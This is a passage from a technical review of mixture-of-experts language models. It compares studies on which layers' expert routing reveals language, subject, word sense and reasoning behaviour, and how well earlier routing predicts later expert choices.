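| 34 | 0.666 | 0.483 | 0.156 |
| 38 | 0.616 | 0.401 | 0.118 |

Identical tokens share most experts at the input layer, where little context has reached the router. By layers 14 to 20, their overlap has fallen to about 0.6. Overlap between different tokens rises to a peak at layer 14, where it is 14 times the chance level. Hayashi and colleagues interpret this as a shift from routing by token identity to routing by context. The results support a weaker conclusion, since identical tokens still share far more experts than different ones do at layer 14. Overlap between identical tokens also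 reaches its lowest point later than the paper's summary suggests, at layer 26 in equivalent programs and at layer 38 in the others.

The gap between the first two columns roughly shows how much the surrounding program affects the routing of an unchanged token, although the columns may contain different mixes of tokens. The gap is 0.12 at layer 0 and widest at layer 38, where it is 0.22. So the layer where different tokens are routed most similarly need not be the layer where routing best distinguishes one program from another.

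A more direct test used twenty pairs of programs, each pair sharing every token up to a fork. Just after the fork, the mean overlap in expert selections for identical tokens was 0.578. After 200 more tokens, it was 0.294. Only the context and position had changed, so neither figure is consistent with a router that responds to the token alone. Overlap did not differ detectably between layers with full attention and layers with linear attention (p = 0.84 for identical tokens). The experiment shows that routing depends on context, but it used a single prompt, so it can't show whether routing differs between tasks.

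### Kinds of prompt in OLMoE

Avinash compared different tasks directly, using the 80 prompts in four categories described earlier. OLMoE-1B-7B generated 32 tokens in response to each prompt, and the signatures cover both the prompt and the response. The similarity between signatures was 0.83 to 0.85 within each category and mostly 0.58 to 0.64 across categories. When Avinash projected the signatures onto two dimensions, the stories formed a group well apart from the rest, and code and mathematics lay next to each other.

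The separation between categories (Cohen's d), computed for each layer, was weakest in the early layers and peaked around layer 13 of 16. This is only partial evidence against the punctuation explanation. The first router's input already includes brackets and equals signs, so if they alone separated the categories, we would expect strong separation there too. However, later layers can also build features from the same symbols, and d can rise when similarities vary less within each group.

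The classifier used all 1,024 entries of the signature at once, so its 92.5% accuracy shows that the routing as a whole reveals the category but does not help locate the peak. A probe on each layer would be needed to show where the routing reveals the category. A peak at layer 13 also leaves very few later layers for a plateau. One model and 80 prompts are too little evidence to make much of the difference between layer 13 and its neighbours.

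### Reasoning behaviours in Qwen3-30B-A3B

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng put the peak much earlier in the network. They probed for six reasoning behaviours, such as planning or reflection, using Qwen3-30B-A3B's solutions to 330 mathematics problems, which ranged from school exercises to competition questions. The solutions contained 78,955 sentences or clauses.

| What the probe reads | Layers | Macro-F1 per token |
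|---|---|---|
| Router logits, one layer | 12 | 0.608 |
| Hidden state, one layer | 14 | 0.658 |
| Router logits, nine layers | 8–16 | 0.659 |
| Router logits, fifteen layers | 5–19 | 0.653 |
| Always the most frequent behaviour | none | 0.096 |

The best single router layer, layer 12, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.584 to 0.630. Combining nine layers adds 4.1 to 6.1 points (95% confidence interval), so neighbouring routers carry information about the behaviour that layer 12 lacks. Widening the window to fifteen layers brought no further gain. All these windows end at or before layer 19, so the results do not show whether routers in the upper half of the model would have added anything.

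Readouts of the text alone scored lower than the router. GPT-5.5's labels are a little uncertain, because the paper reports no check of them against human annotators. They depend on more than stock phrases, since 29% of the segments labelled as reflection contain no expression of doubt and 13% of those labelled as execution contain one.

A second analysis of the same model gives a much flatter picture. Here Wang, Fayyaz and Peng asked whether a behaviour recruits the same experts in different subjects. They used 1,980 solutions from six datasets covering mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and common sense. With S as the set of experts selected for a token, they computed for each behaviour b and expert e, within one dataset and at one layer,

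$$a_{b,e} = \Pr(e \in S \mid b) - \Pr(e \in S).$$

If the router selects an expert for 20% of planning text and 12% of all text in the dataset, that expert's entry for planning is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. Subtracting the overall rate keeps generalist experts from scoring highly for every behaviour. The 128 entries at a layer form an expert profile.

At layer 12, profiles of the same behaviour in different datasets had a mean correlation of 0.729, compared with −0.107 for profiles of different behaviours. The ten experts most associated with each behaviour also overlapped across datasets, with a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.511, compared with 0.202 after shuffling the labels within each solution. For planning, reflection and conclusion, six of the top ten experts were the same in all six datasets. Layer 12 had the widest gap between same-behaviour and different-behaviour correlations, but layers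 24 and 36 nearly tied with it, so Wang, Fayyaz and Peng treat layer 12 as the best layer they observed and do not claim to have validated the choice.

Their transfer test used layer 36, about three quarters of the way through the model. They took a behaviour's top ten experts in one dataset and ranked the segments of another by how often the router selected those experts. The mean AUC was 0.768, meaning that a segment with the behaviour outranked one without it 76.8% of the time (chance would give 50%). Reflection transferred best, at 0.863, and execution worst, at 0.631. Dropping the first five tokens of each segment lowered the mean only to 0.725, so opening phrases such as "Wait" explain little of the result. Experts are therefore still strongly associated with behaviours 24 layers after layer 12, where a probe works best.

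### Word sense, grammar and parts of speech

Some studies use labels for single words. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, took 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". They asked six models to define the word and compared the experts selected at each layer. The prompt ended with the word, so each model had already read the whole sentence when it reached that word.

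They corrected the overlap for chance, because their models range from two experts out of eight to eight out of 256. If o is the number of shared experts, k the number selected and N the total, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}.$$

The overlap score averages 0 for two random selections and is 1 for two identical ones. DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 experts, so two random selections share 0.25 experts on average, and two selections that share six experts score (6 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25) = 0.74. In Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8, two selections that share one expert score 0.33.

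In all six models the overlap was higher when the word had the same sense (p < 0.001, averaged over layers), and the gap was widest in the middle layers. DeepSeek-R1 had the clearest pattern. The two Llama 4 models select only one routed expert per token, and their curves were noisy. In a further test, Olson and colleagues kept the sentence the same and changed the word, for instance from "glorious" to "splendid" or to "notable". The closer synonym shared more experts with the original word in every model. Routing by token alone would not easily explain this, since all three words are different tokens. The effects are small, with gaps of a few hundredths on the normalised scale when averaged over layers. Olson and colleagues place the peak in the middle layers but do not name a specific layer.

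Gopinath and colleagues measured mutual information at each of the four routers in their eight-layer English–German model. Their three categories were lexical (irregular forms such as "went"), grammatical (regular past tenses and agreement) and syntactic (words that introduce or head a subordinate clause). They took one token per category from each sentence. They trained one version of the model on English first and German later, and another on both languages mixed from the start.

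| Training and test language | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English first, both languages | 0.052 | 0.038 | 0.115 | 0.021 |
| English first, English only | 0.051 | 0.037 | 0.103 | 0.057 |
| English first, German only | 0.136 | 0.091 | 0.144 | 0.005 |
| Mixed, both languages | 0.195 | 0.067 | 0.260 | 0.074 |
| Mixed, English only | 0.381 | 0.136 | 0.646 | 0.114 |
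| Mixed, German only | 0.136 | 0.080 | 0.112 | 0.065 |

The values peak at layer 5 in every row except the last, where layer 1 is highest. Every row dips at layer 3, so each curve has two high points. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports a similar shape in OLMoE-1B-7B, where a measure of how far experts depart from their layer's typical input rises early and then rises further in the middle layers. In the bilingual model, the final router carries much less information than the router at the peak, and a second training run reproduced both the peak in the middle and the fall at the end. The association is weak, since 0.115 is at most about a tenth of the value that would identify the category with certainty.

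Among the word-level labels, part of speech shows up earliest in expert selections, at least in some models. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech from the experts it was routed to. Its accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.89 across six models. In DBRX, DeepSeek-MoE and Phi-3.5-MoE, removing the first layers reduced accuracy more than removing the last ones.

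This is weak evidence that routers respond to syntax itself. Guessing the most common class for each word form scored 0.91, higher than every router. Tokens were also assigned to the training and test sets individually, so the same words could appear in both. A classifier that recovered the word from its early routing would produce the same result.

### The peaks by relative depth

The table gives each peak as the number of layers up to and including it, divided by the total number of layers. Two entries are ranges because it is unclear whether layer numbers start at zero or one.

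| Study | Model | Label | Measure | Peak | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Fayyaz and Peng | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reasoning behaviour | Probe on router logits | Layer 12 of 48 | 27% |
| Wang, Fayyaz and Peng | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reasoning behaviour | Agreement of expert profiles | Layer 12, with 24 and 36 close behind | 27%, 52%, 77% |
| Hayashi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None (different tokens, shared prompt) | Jaccard similarity | Layer 14 of 40 | 38% |
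| Olson and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and five others | Word sense | Overlap corrected for chance | Middle layers | Near half |
| *The Expert Strikes Back* | OLMoE-1B-7B | Type of input | Departure from the layer's average | Middle layers, after an early rise | Near half |
| Gopinath and colleagues | Bilingual model | Word category | Mutual information | Layer 5 of 8 | 63–75% |
| Avinash | OLMoE-1B-7B | Prompt category | Cohen's d | About layer 13 of 16 | 81–88% |

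Parts of speech have no entry because removing layers from the ends does not identify a single peak. The other entries vary widely in precision. A peak found among four routers could be a quarter of the network away from the true maximum, and "middle layers" covers perhaps a third of a model. Errors of that size still cannot account for the difference between 27% and 81%.

### What could explain the spread

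Labels close to the wording do not always peak earlier than more abstract ones. Whether a past tense is regular depends on little more than the verb itself, but these word categories peak at 63 to 75% depth, well after the reasoning behaviours. The label still clearly has some effect on where the peak falls. Chen, Cai and colleagues found routing most alike across languages in the middle layers, so language is hardest to read from routing there. In the eight-layer model of *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), routing separates languages least in the first MoE layer and most in the last.

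Studies that label text by subject or source also disagree about depth. *DBES* found that expert selections for different domains differed most in the middle of one Qwen model but were still diverging at the last layer of DeepSeek-R1. *Seeing but Not Thinking* counted an expert as a mathematics expert if the router selected it more often for mathematics than for general text by a set margin, and found most of these experts in the middle layers. In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, mutual information between expert and domain rises towards the deepest layers, while *RouterInterp* found little difference between domains at any depth of GPT-OSS-20B. The studies define domains differently, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such different patterns across layers.

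The choice of measure accounts for part of the disagreement. For the same six behaviours in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the probe favoured layer 12, while expert profiles differed little between layers 12, 24 and 36. A probe is scored on individual tokens it has not seen, whereas a profile averages over many segments and can stay stable even if single tokens become harder to classify. The profiles also came from more datasets and used selections instead of logits, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the measure. In OLMoE, one measure rises most in the middle layers and Avinash's peaks near the end, but the two use different labels as well as different formulas.

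Pooling is a weaker explanation for why the peaks fall at different depths. Avinash's signatures pool whole prompts and have the latest peak, while Wang, Fayyaz and Peng scored single tokens and found an early one. But Gopinath and colleagues also compared single tokens, and their peak is late. Pooling usually shrinks the differences between good layers without changing their order. It could move a peak only if errors were more alike from token to token at some depths than at others, because extra tokens help less where errors are more alike. None of these studies measured how alike the errors were at each layer.

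Model size does not explain where the peaks fall either. The peak comes roughly 70% of the way through the layers in the bilingual model (86 million parameters), roughly 80% in OLMoE (7 billion) and roughly 27% in Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion). Olson and colleagues provide the best comparison, because they applied the same label and measure to models of 16 to 671 billion parameters. The gap between senses generally grew with size, but it stayed widest in the middle layers. The part-of-speech results do not follow size either. DBRX (132 billion) and DeepSeek-MoE (16 billion) relied more on early layers, while Mixtral, whose size is between theirs, did not.

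Relative depth may be misleading. The peak comes at the thirteenth layer from the input in Qwen3-30B-A3B and at the thirteenth or fourteenth in OLMoE. If models need the same number of layers to work out a label regardless of their depth, a deeper model would peak at a smaller fraction of its depth. Two models with different labels are far too few to establish this, and the match may be a coincidence.

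Training can move the peak even when the architecture, labels and measure stay the same. In the bilingual model, German categories were most readable at layer 5 when English came first and at layer 1 when the languages were mixed. Under mixed training, the language that showed the stronger specialisation also changed between the first and second runs. A peak found in one trained model may therefore depend partly on how that model happened to be trained.

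Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that expert specialisation varies with depth because the geometry of the hidden states does, which could account for all of these results. If they are right, the best layer for identifying the task would be the one where the hidden state separates the label most clearly for the router, and it could differ between models and labels. The probes in Qwen3-30B-A3B fit this account, since they peak at layer 14 for the hidden state and layer 12 for the router. That is a single case, and testing the idea would require running the same hidden-state probes on the models in the other studies in the table.

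### Is there a middle peak followed by a plateau?

*What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match, though it measures the router's influence on the model's prediction rather than how much information expert selections carry about the task. The study slightly disturbed the router logits at one layer at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. It tested Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on questions about emotions in television dialogue, the MMLU exam benchmark and school mathematics. For all three kinds of question, the effect rose steeply in the early layers, peaked at around layers 8 to 12 and then gradually levelled off.

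Their other curve, which ends differently, shows the share of tokens that go to "driver experts", those with an especially large effect on the prediction. In all three models this share peaks around the middle, drops, and then rises again in the deeper layers. The late rise matters for any claim that the task settles early, because it would mean that influential experts become more active again near the output. Neither curve measures how well routing reveals the kind of question, since a disturbance can change the next word a great deal while the model goes on solving the same problem.

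Two studies of models that process images or video report something like a plateau, but without a middle peak. *RoMod* (2026), on detecting unusual events in video, compared the hidden-state channels that best separate normal from abnormal clips with the channels that matter most to routing. In a 40-layer Qwen model, the two were unrelated in the early layers. Their correlation rose from layer 19 and averaged about 0.41 from there to layer 40, where it reached its maximum of 0.589. In the 30-layer Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the correlation rose from layer 15 and peaked at 0.326 in layer 28.

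*From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) found that routing distinguished two classes of example best near the input. Separate probes on the routing probabilities of individual layers in a 48-layer Qwen vision-language model had an AUC of 0.901 at layer 0, a peak of 0.984 at layer 2, and a roughly level 0.92 to 0.96 at layers 24 to 36. A probe on all layers together reached 0.999, which suggests that the layers do not all carry the same information. Chen, Yu and colleagues found no peak when they used routing to choose among answers, since no single tenth of the layers differed significantly from the full network.

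## Does the information stay level in later layers?

It depends on the label. A problem's final answer can be predicted from the routing about equally well at every depth, though the test for this is fairly insensitive. Information about the language of a text is lowest in the middle layers and rises again near the output. Subject matter mostly becomes harder to predict from the routing by the last layer of the large Qwen model, but not in DeepSeek-R1.

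### A flat curve for the final answer

The main evidence for a plateau comes from the method by which Chen, Yu and colleagues pick one of 64 attempts at a problem. For each attempt i they took the router weights z at a fixed point, the marker where the model passes from its working to its final response. They then scored the attempt by adding up its weighted Jaccard similarity to its ten nearest neighbours:

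$$q_i = \sum_{j \in N_{10}(i)} J_w(z_i, z_j).$$

The answer comes from the attempt with the highest score. This amounts to a vote in which attempts with similar routing count as agreeing, and it succeeds when the largest cluster has the right answer.

The researchers tested the effect of depth by repeating the selection with only a tenth of the layers at a time, which is two or three layers in GPT-OSS-20B and about five in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each figure below is the percentage of 3,786 model–problem combinations for which the selected answer was correct.

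| Tenth of the layers | 1 (shallowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 (deepest) | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (%) | 70.73 | 71.24 | 70.31 | 70.05 | 70.73 | 70.81 | 70.71 | 70.36 | 70.36 | 70.29 | 71.16 |

To calculate Cochran's Q for the ten tenths, let C_j be the number of problems that tenth j gets right, C̄ the mean of these numbers, and R_i the number of tenths that get problem i right. Then

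$$Q = \frac{10 \cdot 9 \cdot \sum_j (C_j - \bar{C})^2}{\sum_i R_i\,(10 - R_i)}.$$

If all tenths are equally accurate, Q averages about 9. The observed value was 6.72 (p = 0.67), so the tenths differed slightly less than expected by chance. Leaving out any one tenth never changed accuracy by more than 0.47 points.

The result is still weak evidence that the layers carry equal information. A problem adds to the denominator of Q only if some tenths get it right and others get it wrong. The accuracies and the value of Q imply that all ten tenths were right or all ten were wrong on at least 39% of the problems, so those problems cannot show a difference between layers. On some of them, the 64 attempts probably all gave the same answer, so any selection method would have done equally well.

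Selecting attempts by their routing also adds little to accuracy. In a related experiment that read 16 tokens from the marker onwards, it scored 74.65%, while choosing at random among the same attempts scored 71.79%. The gain was 6.9 points in mathematics, 1.6 in science and 2.0 in code, and science and code make up three quarters of the problems in the layer test. Even if a tenth of the layers lost much of the useful signal, the overall score could therefore fall by only a point or so. For the shallowest tenth, the data are compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points.

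Pooling makes the test even less sensitive. Each tenth combines several layers, each score adds up ten similarities, and the vote depends only on which cluster is densest. If the clusters overlap more at one depth than at another, the same cluster may still win the vote. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while the underlying signal changes, as it can with a majority vote over many tokens. A more sensitive test would measure, layer by layer, how often an attempt's nearest neighbours in routing share its final answer.

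By the time the model reaches the marker, it has usually stated the answer in its working, and attention can bring that answer to the routers from the early layers on. A flat curve at that point would mean that a finished answer is visible at every depth, but it would not show where in the network the model worked the answer out.

The curve is also flat only when the marker is read alone. With 16 tokens, the tenths differed (p = 0.0065), mainly because of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA, the middle tenths scored about 3 points lower than the shallow ones, while the gap on all other problems was 0.2 points and not significant. This dip fits neither a plateau nor a peak in the middle layers. It may occur because the longer reading includes the opening words of the response, which routing in early layers may reflect more closely than routing in middle layers.

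### Language information returns near the output

The evidence against a plateau is strongest for language. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares translations of the same sentences in English and 12 other languages. It averages the router's softmax shares over each sentence, then measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the averages for the English sentence and its translation. Without further adjustment, this divergence equals the mutual information between the language and a single expert, so its curve across layers is close to a curve of the information about language.

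The divergence is adjusted because routing entropy falls with depth, and falls faster in other languages than in English. Without the adjustment, divergence could rise in late layers merely because routing is concentrated on fewer experts.

The adjusted curve is U-shaped. Routing for other languages differs most from routing for English in the first and last layers and least in between. The U shape is clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B and also clear in GPT-OSS-20B, the only one of the four models in which the first layers diverge more than the last. In Phi-3.5-MoE, whose first-layer router sends every language to the same few experts, the U shape appears only if the first two layers are left out. OLMoE, which its developers trained almost entirely on English, shows the U shape for French and Chinese but not for most of the other languages.

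That exception suggests the dip depends on the model's proficiency in the language. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between divergence from English and accuracy on a reading test was between −0.95 and −0.80. In GPT-OSS-20B it was weaker, between −0.60 and −0.40. For Bambara, on which the models score close to chance, routing stays far from English throughout. The models also route related languages similarly, but Bandarkar and colleagues found that relatedness explains only a small part of the pattern.

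Chen, Cai and colleagues found the same shape in Qwen3-30B-A3B with a different measure. They took the experts that each language uses most and calculated how much of an expert's use comes from a single language:

$$W_\ell = \frac{p_\ell}{\sum_{m} p_m},$$

where p_ℓ is the share of tokens in language ℓ that go to the expert, and the sum runs over all the languages. Suppose the router selects an expert for 30% of Bengali tokens and for 2% of tokens in each of nine other languages. Then W for Bengali is 0.30 / 0.48 = 0.63. An expert counts as exclusive to a language if W exceeds a fixed threshold.

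The number of exclusive experts is high in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the output. English and Chinese have the most, Swahili and Bengali have a fair number, and languages such as French and Japanese have very few. The late return of language information may therefore not be equally strong for every language.

In a third study, *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) listed the most-used experts for each language at each layer and calculated each list's Jaccard similarity to the English list. They used the benchmarks MGSM, which has the same school mathematics problems in every language, and TyDiQA, which has separate questions and passages for each language. The values below are averages over nine languages for MGSM and eight for TyDiQA.

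| Model and benchmark | Shallow layers | Middle layers | Deep layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MGSM | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, TyDiQA | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, MGSM | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, TyDiQA | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Overlap fell from the middle to the deep layers in all 34 combinations of model, benchmark and language, but the rise before that was less regular. In Qwen3-30B-A3B on MGSM, overlap for Swahili goes from 0.04 to 0.19 and back to 0.04, while overlap for Spanish stays at 0.52 and 0.51 before dropping to 0.25. Zheng and colleagues describe a middle peak in both models, but Phi-3.5-MoE has none on TyDiQA. Phi-3.5-MoE has only 16 experts per layer, so the lists of experts being compared are short and one shared expert can change the overlap substantially.

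For comparison, lists of 128 experts drawn from all layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B together had a similarity of 0.95 between two halves of the data for one language, 0.74 between Spanish and French, 0.24 between English and Chinese, and 0.01 between random lists. These values do not apply exactly to single layers. Similarity also depends on the text used, since Bengali on one benchmark had a similarity of only 0.67 with Bengali on the other. This is a reason to trust MGSM more than TyDiQA here, because only MGSM keeps the content the same across languages.

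### Where language information is low, information about meaning is high

A sentence and its translation share a meaning but few tokens. If a router sends both to similar experts, it must be responding to something other than the words, most likely meaning. The word-sense results of Olson and colleagues fit this, since the gap between senses was also widest in the middle layers.

Bandarkar and colleagues provide a more direct comparison because they applied the same divergence measure to subject matter. They compared medical instructions and mathematics problems with general English text. Divergence was greatest in the middle layers and lower at both ends, the reverse of the pattern for language. The effect was weaker than for language and may partly reflect format, since instructions and exercises are written differently from general prose.

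Language information is lowest in the middle layers but not absent. With an average overlap of 0.38, many experts are still used heavily in one language but not in English. Pooling all the tokens of a passage might therefore reveal its language at every layer, making the information seem level despite the dip.

In the last layers, by contrast, a single token may be enough. Bandarkar and colleagues drew random pairs of tokens from the same sentence and counted the experts each pair shared. Non-English pairs generally shared more experts than English pairs, and the difference was much larger in the last layers. In those layers, a small group of experts seems to handle most of the tokens in a given non-English language, whereas English tokens are spread over many experts.

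### Subject matter in five large models

*DBES* examines subject matter in larger models, using a benchmark of nine datasets that include competition mathematics, medical exam questions, legal tasks and programming. It records which experts processed the tokens that each model generated, and compares the domains by the cosine similarity of their expert use at the first, middle and last layers.

The similarity between domains does not level off in the later layers of either model. In Qwen3-235B-Thinking, most domains separate by the middle layer and rejoin by the last. Medicine is the exception, with a similarity to other domains of only about 0.2 from the first layer on. In DeepSeek-R1, the similarities start above 0.9 and the domains keep moving apart. The comparison covers only three layers, so it cannot show whether the Qwen domains rejoin gradually or only at the very end.

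*DBES* also measures how strongly each domain concentrates on a few experts. If P_d(e) is the share of domain d's selections that go to expert e, and the layer has E experts, the specialisation score is the divergence from uniform use:

$$S_d = \sum_{e} P_d(e)\,\log\frac{P_d(e)}{1/E}.$$

A score of 0 means that the domain uses all experts equally. The table gives the score for medicine and the plain average for the seven other datasets. (The benchmark includes two medical datasets, but their scores are almost identical.)

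| Model | Medicine: first, middle, last layer | Others: first, middle, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.45, 0.85, 0.82 | 0.23, 0.63, 0.42 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.96, 0.85, 1.90 | 0.24, 0.74, 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.69, 0.57, 0.81 | 0.30, 0.55, 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.06, 0.31, 0.68 | 0.04, 0.23, 0.29 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.15, 0.49, 0.72 | 0.09, 0.40, 0.28 |

A high score does not mean that the domains are separate. If mathematics and law both sent every token to the same eight experts, both would have the highest possible score and routing could not tell them apart. The scores do set an upper limit on what routing can reveal. With D equally common domains, P̄ the average of their distributions and U uniform use, the mutual information between the domain and a single selected expert is

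$$I = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d \mathrm{KL}(P_d \,\|\, \bar{P}) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d S_d - \mathrm{KL}(\bar{P}\,\|\,U) \;\le\; \frac{1}{D}\sum_d S_d,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Averaged over medicine and the seven other datasets, the limit at DeepSeek-R1's first layer is about 0.04. Identifying one of eight domains with certainty would take 2.08 nats, or 3 bits. A single expert choice at that layer therefore reveals almost nothing about the subject. At the last layer the limit is 0.34, which leaves room for the separation that the similarity comparison found.

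### Does reasoning training make the last layers more specialised?

*DBES* describes a "terminal surge" in Qwen models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning, and suggests that these models use their deep layers for specialised reasoning. The best comparison is between the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-30B, which have the same architecture. For medicine, both versions score 0.85 in the middle, but at the last layer the Instruct version scores 0.82 and the Thinking version scores 1.90. With 8 of 128 experts selected, the highest possible score is log 16, or 2.77 in natural logarithms.

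The surge is mostly confined to medicine. In the Thinking version, the score holds steady on one of the two programming datasets (0.62 to 0.63) and falls on every other non-medical dataset. The mathematics score falls from 0.76 to 0.31, further than in the Instruct version (0.68 to 0.41), although one might expect reasoning training to affect mathematics most. Scores for medicine also rise at the end in GLM-4.6, which *DBES* places among the standard models. *DBES* also puts DeepSeek-R1, another model with reasoning training, in that group, although that model's scores rise from the middle to the last layer in six of the eight domains.

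Repetitive medical text could also explain the concentrated routing at the last layer. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, medicine already scores 0.96 at the first layer, while the other datasets score between 0.13 and 0.36. The first router has seen very little context, so such a high score suggests that the generated medical text uses an unusually narrow range of tokens. Because the two versions generated their own text, the comparison does not separate a change in the router from a change in what the model wrote. Running both versions on the same medical text would separate them.

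### How one model can have all three patterns

Information about each label follows its own curve across the layers, so it can level off for one label, fall for another and return for a third. Suppose a router sorts tokens into four groups, so that its choice carries 2 bits, and the text varies independently in reasoning behaviour, subject and language, each with two equally common values.

| Layer | What the router sorts by | Bits about behaviour | Bits about subject | Bits about language |
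|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Language and word form | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | Behaviour and subject | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Late | Behaviour and language | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total information in the routing is 2 bits at every layer. From the middle layers on, the curve for behaviour is flat, the curve for subject falls, and the curve for language returns to its early level. The hidden state may still encode the subject after the router stops sorting by it, so the model hasn't necessarily lost that information.

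Real routers can carry more information than this one. A selection of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B can carry about 40 bits, so information about language can return without displacing information about the subject. In DeepSeek-R1, domains are furthest apart at the last layer, which suggests that late layers do not have to bring subjects together.

Versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B come closest to showing all three patterns in one model. All three multilingual studies find that language information returns in later layers. Expert profiles for reasoning behaviours are about as distinct at layers 24 and 36 as at layer 12. Subject information probably falls, because in the Instruct version concentration is lower at the last layer than in the middle for every dataset. However, concentration only limits how much subject information the routing can carry. The next table compares these results with those for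 other models and labels.

| Label | Models | From the middle layers to the output | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models | Level | Insensitive test; read after the working is finished |
| Reasoning behaviour | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Roughly level up to layer 36 of 48 | Few layers compared; single-token probes favour layer 12 |
| Word sense | DeepSeek-R1 and five others | Falls | Small effect; noisy curves in the two Llama 4 models |
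| Word category | Small English–German model | Falls at the last router in most tests | Only four routers |
| Subject | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Falls, except for medicine | Three layers |
| Subject | DeepSeek-R1 | Rises | Three layers |
| Language | Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-OSS-20B, Phi-3.5-MoE; OLMoE for French and Chinese | Returns | Weaker in languages with few exclusive experts |

The evidence that the information returns in later layers is much stronger than the evidence that it stays level, because it comes from several models and three different measures of expert use. The evidence that it stays level comes from a test that could easily miss a difference and a comparison of a few layers. A monitor that reads only the middle layers would suit word senses and most subjects in the large Qwen model, but the routers in those layers carry the least information about language.

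## Can later expert choices be predicted from earlier layers?

Simple classifiers can predict the next layer's top expert correctly for about two thirds of tokens, in models where a random guess would be right 1 to 3% of the time. Errors build up when predicting further ahead. It is harder to explain why prediction works at all, since each router reads a different part of the hidden state from the router before it.

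### Splitting the hidden state by what the router can read

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey start from the fact that a router is a linear map. It responds only to certain directions in the hidden state, and anything perpendicular to all of them adds exactly zero to every expert's score. To find those directions, they take the router matrix R, which has one row per expert, and compute its singular value decomposition:

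$$R = U\,\Sigma\,V^{\top}.$$

The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one in the hidden state. Σ holds the strength of the router's response to each direction, and U turns these responses into expert scores. After dropping every direction with a response of zero, they project the hidden state h onto the rest:

$$h^{\text{vis}} = VV^{\top}h, \qquad h^{\text{blind}} = h - VV^{\top}h, \qquad R\,h^{\text{blind}} = 0.$$

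Ye and colleagues call the first part "control" and the second "content". The split needs no training, and it guarantees that only the control part can affect the router's choice at that layer.

Take a hidden state h = (2, 1) and a router with two experts, whose rows are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). Both rows lie on one line, so the router has a single readable direction, v = (0.6, 0.8). The projection is

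$$vv^{\top}h = \begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.2\\1.6\end{pmatrix},$$

which leaves (0.8, −0.6) as the unreadable part. Now let the next layer's router have the rows (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), and suppose for the moment that the hidden state reaches it unchanged.

| Part of the hidden state | Vector | Scores at this layer | Scores at the next layer |
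|---|---|---|---|
| Readable at this layer | (1.2, 1.6) | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Unreadable at this layer | (0.8, −0.6) | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Whole | (2, 1) | 2, −2 | 1, −1 |

In this extreme case, the unreadable part of the vector alone determines the next expert choice. That part is unreadable only to one layer's router. The selected experts and all later layers receive the whole vector.

In real models the unreadable part is much larger than the readable part, because a router cannot have more readable directions than experts. GPT-OSS-20B has 32 experts per layer and a hidden state of 2,880 dimensions, so its routers read about 1% of the directions. In Qwen3-30B-A3B the share is about 6%. Adding the same amount to every expert's score leaves the ranking unchanged, so Labzin and colleagues subtract the average row from the router matrix before decomposing it, which removes one more readable direction.

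### What the two parts predict

Ye and colleagues applied the split to Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4.5-Air, OLMoE, Granite-4-Tiny and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using about two million tokens of web text. They trained probes to predict the highest-scoring expert at the same layer or the next.

| Input to the probe | Top expert at the same layer | Top expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Readable part | about 99% | about 35% |
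| Unreadable part | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The 99% figure mainly confirms the algebra. Ye and colleagues conclude from the other figures that the readable part is short-lived, and that experts transform the unreadable part into what the next router will read.

The probes support this less firmly than the wording suggests. In these models the unreadable part has 15 to 89 times as many dimensions as the readable part, so a probe on it has far more inputs, and that alone may explain some of the gap between 35% and 65–75%. The unreadable part also cannot influence the choice at its own layer, yet it predicts that choice (67%) about as well as it predicts the next one. It must do this because it correlates with the readable part, and the same correlation could account for much of its success at the next layer.

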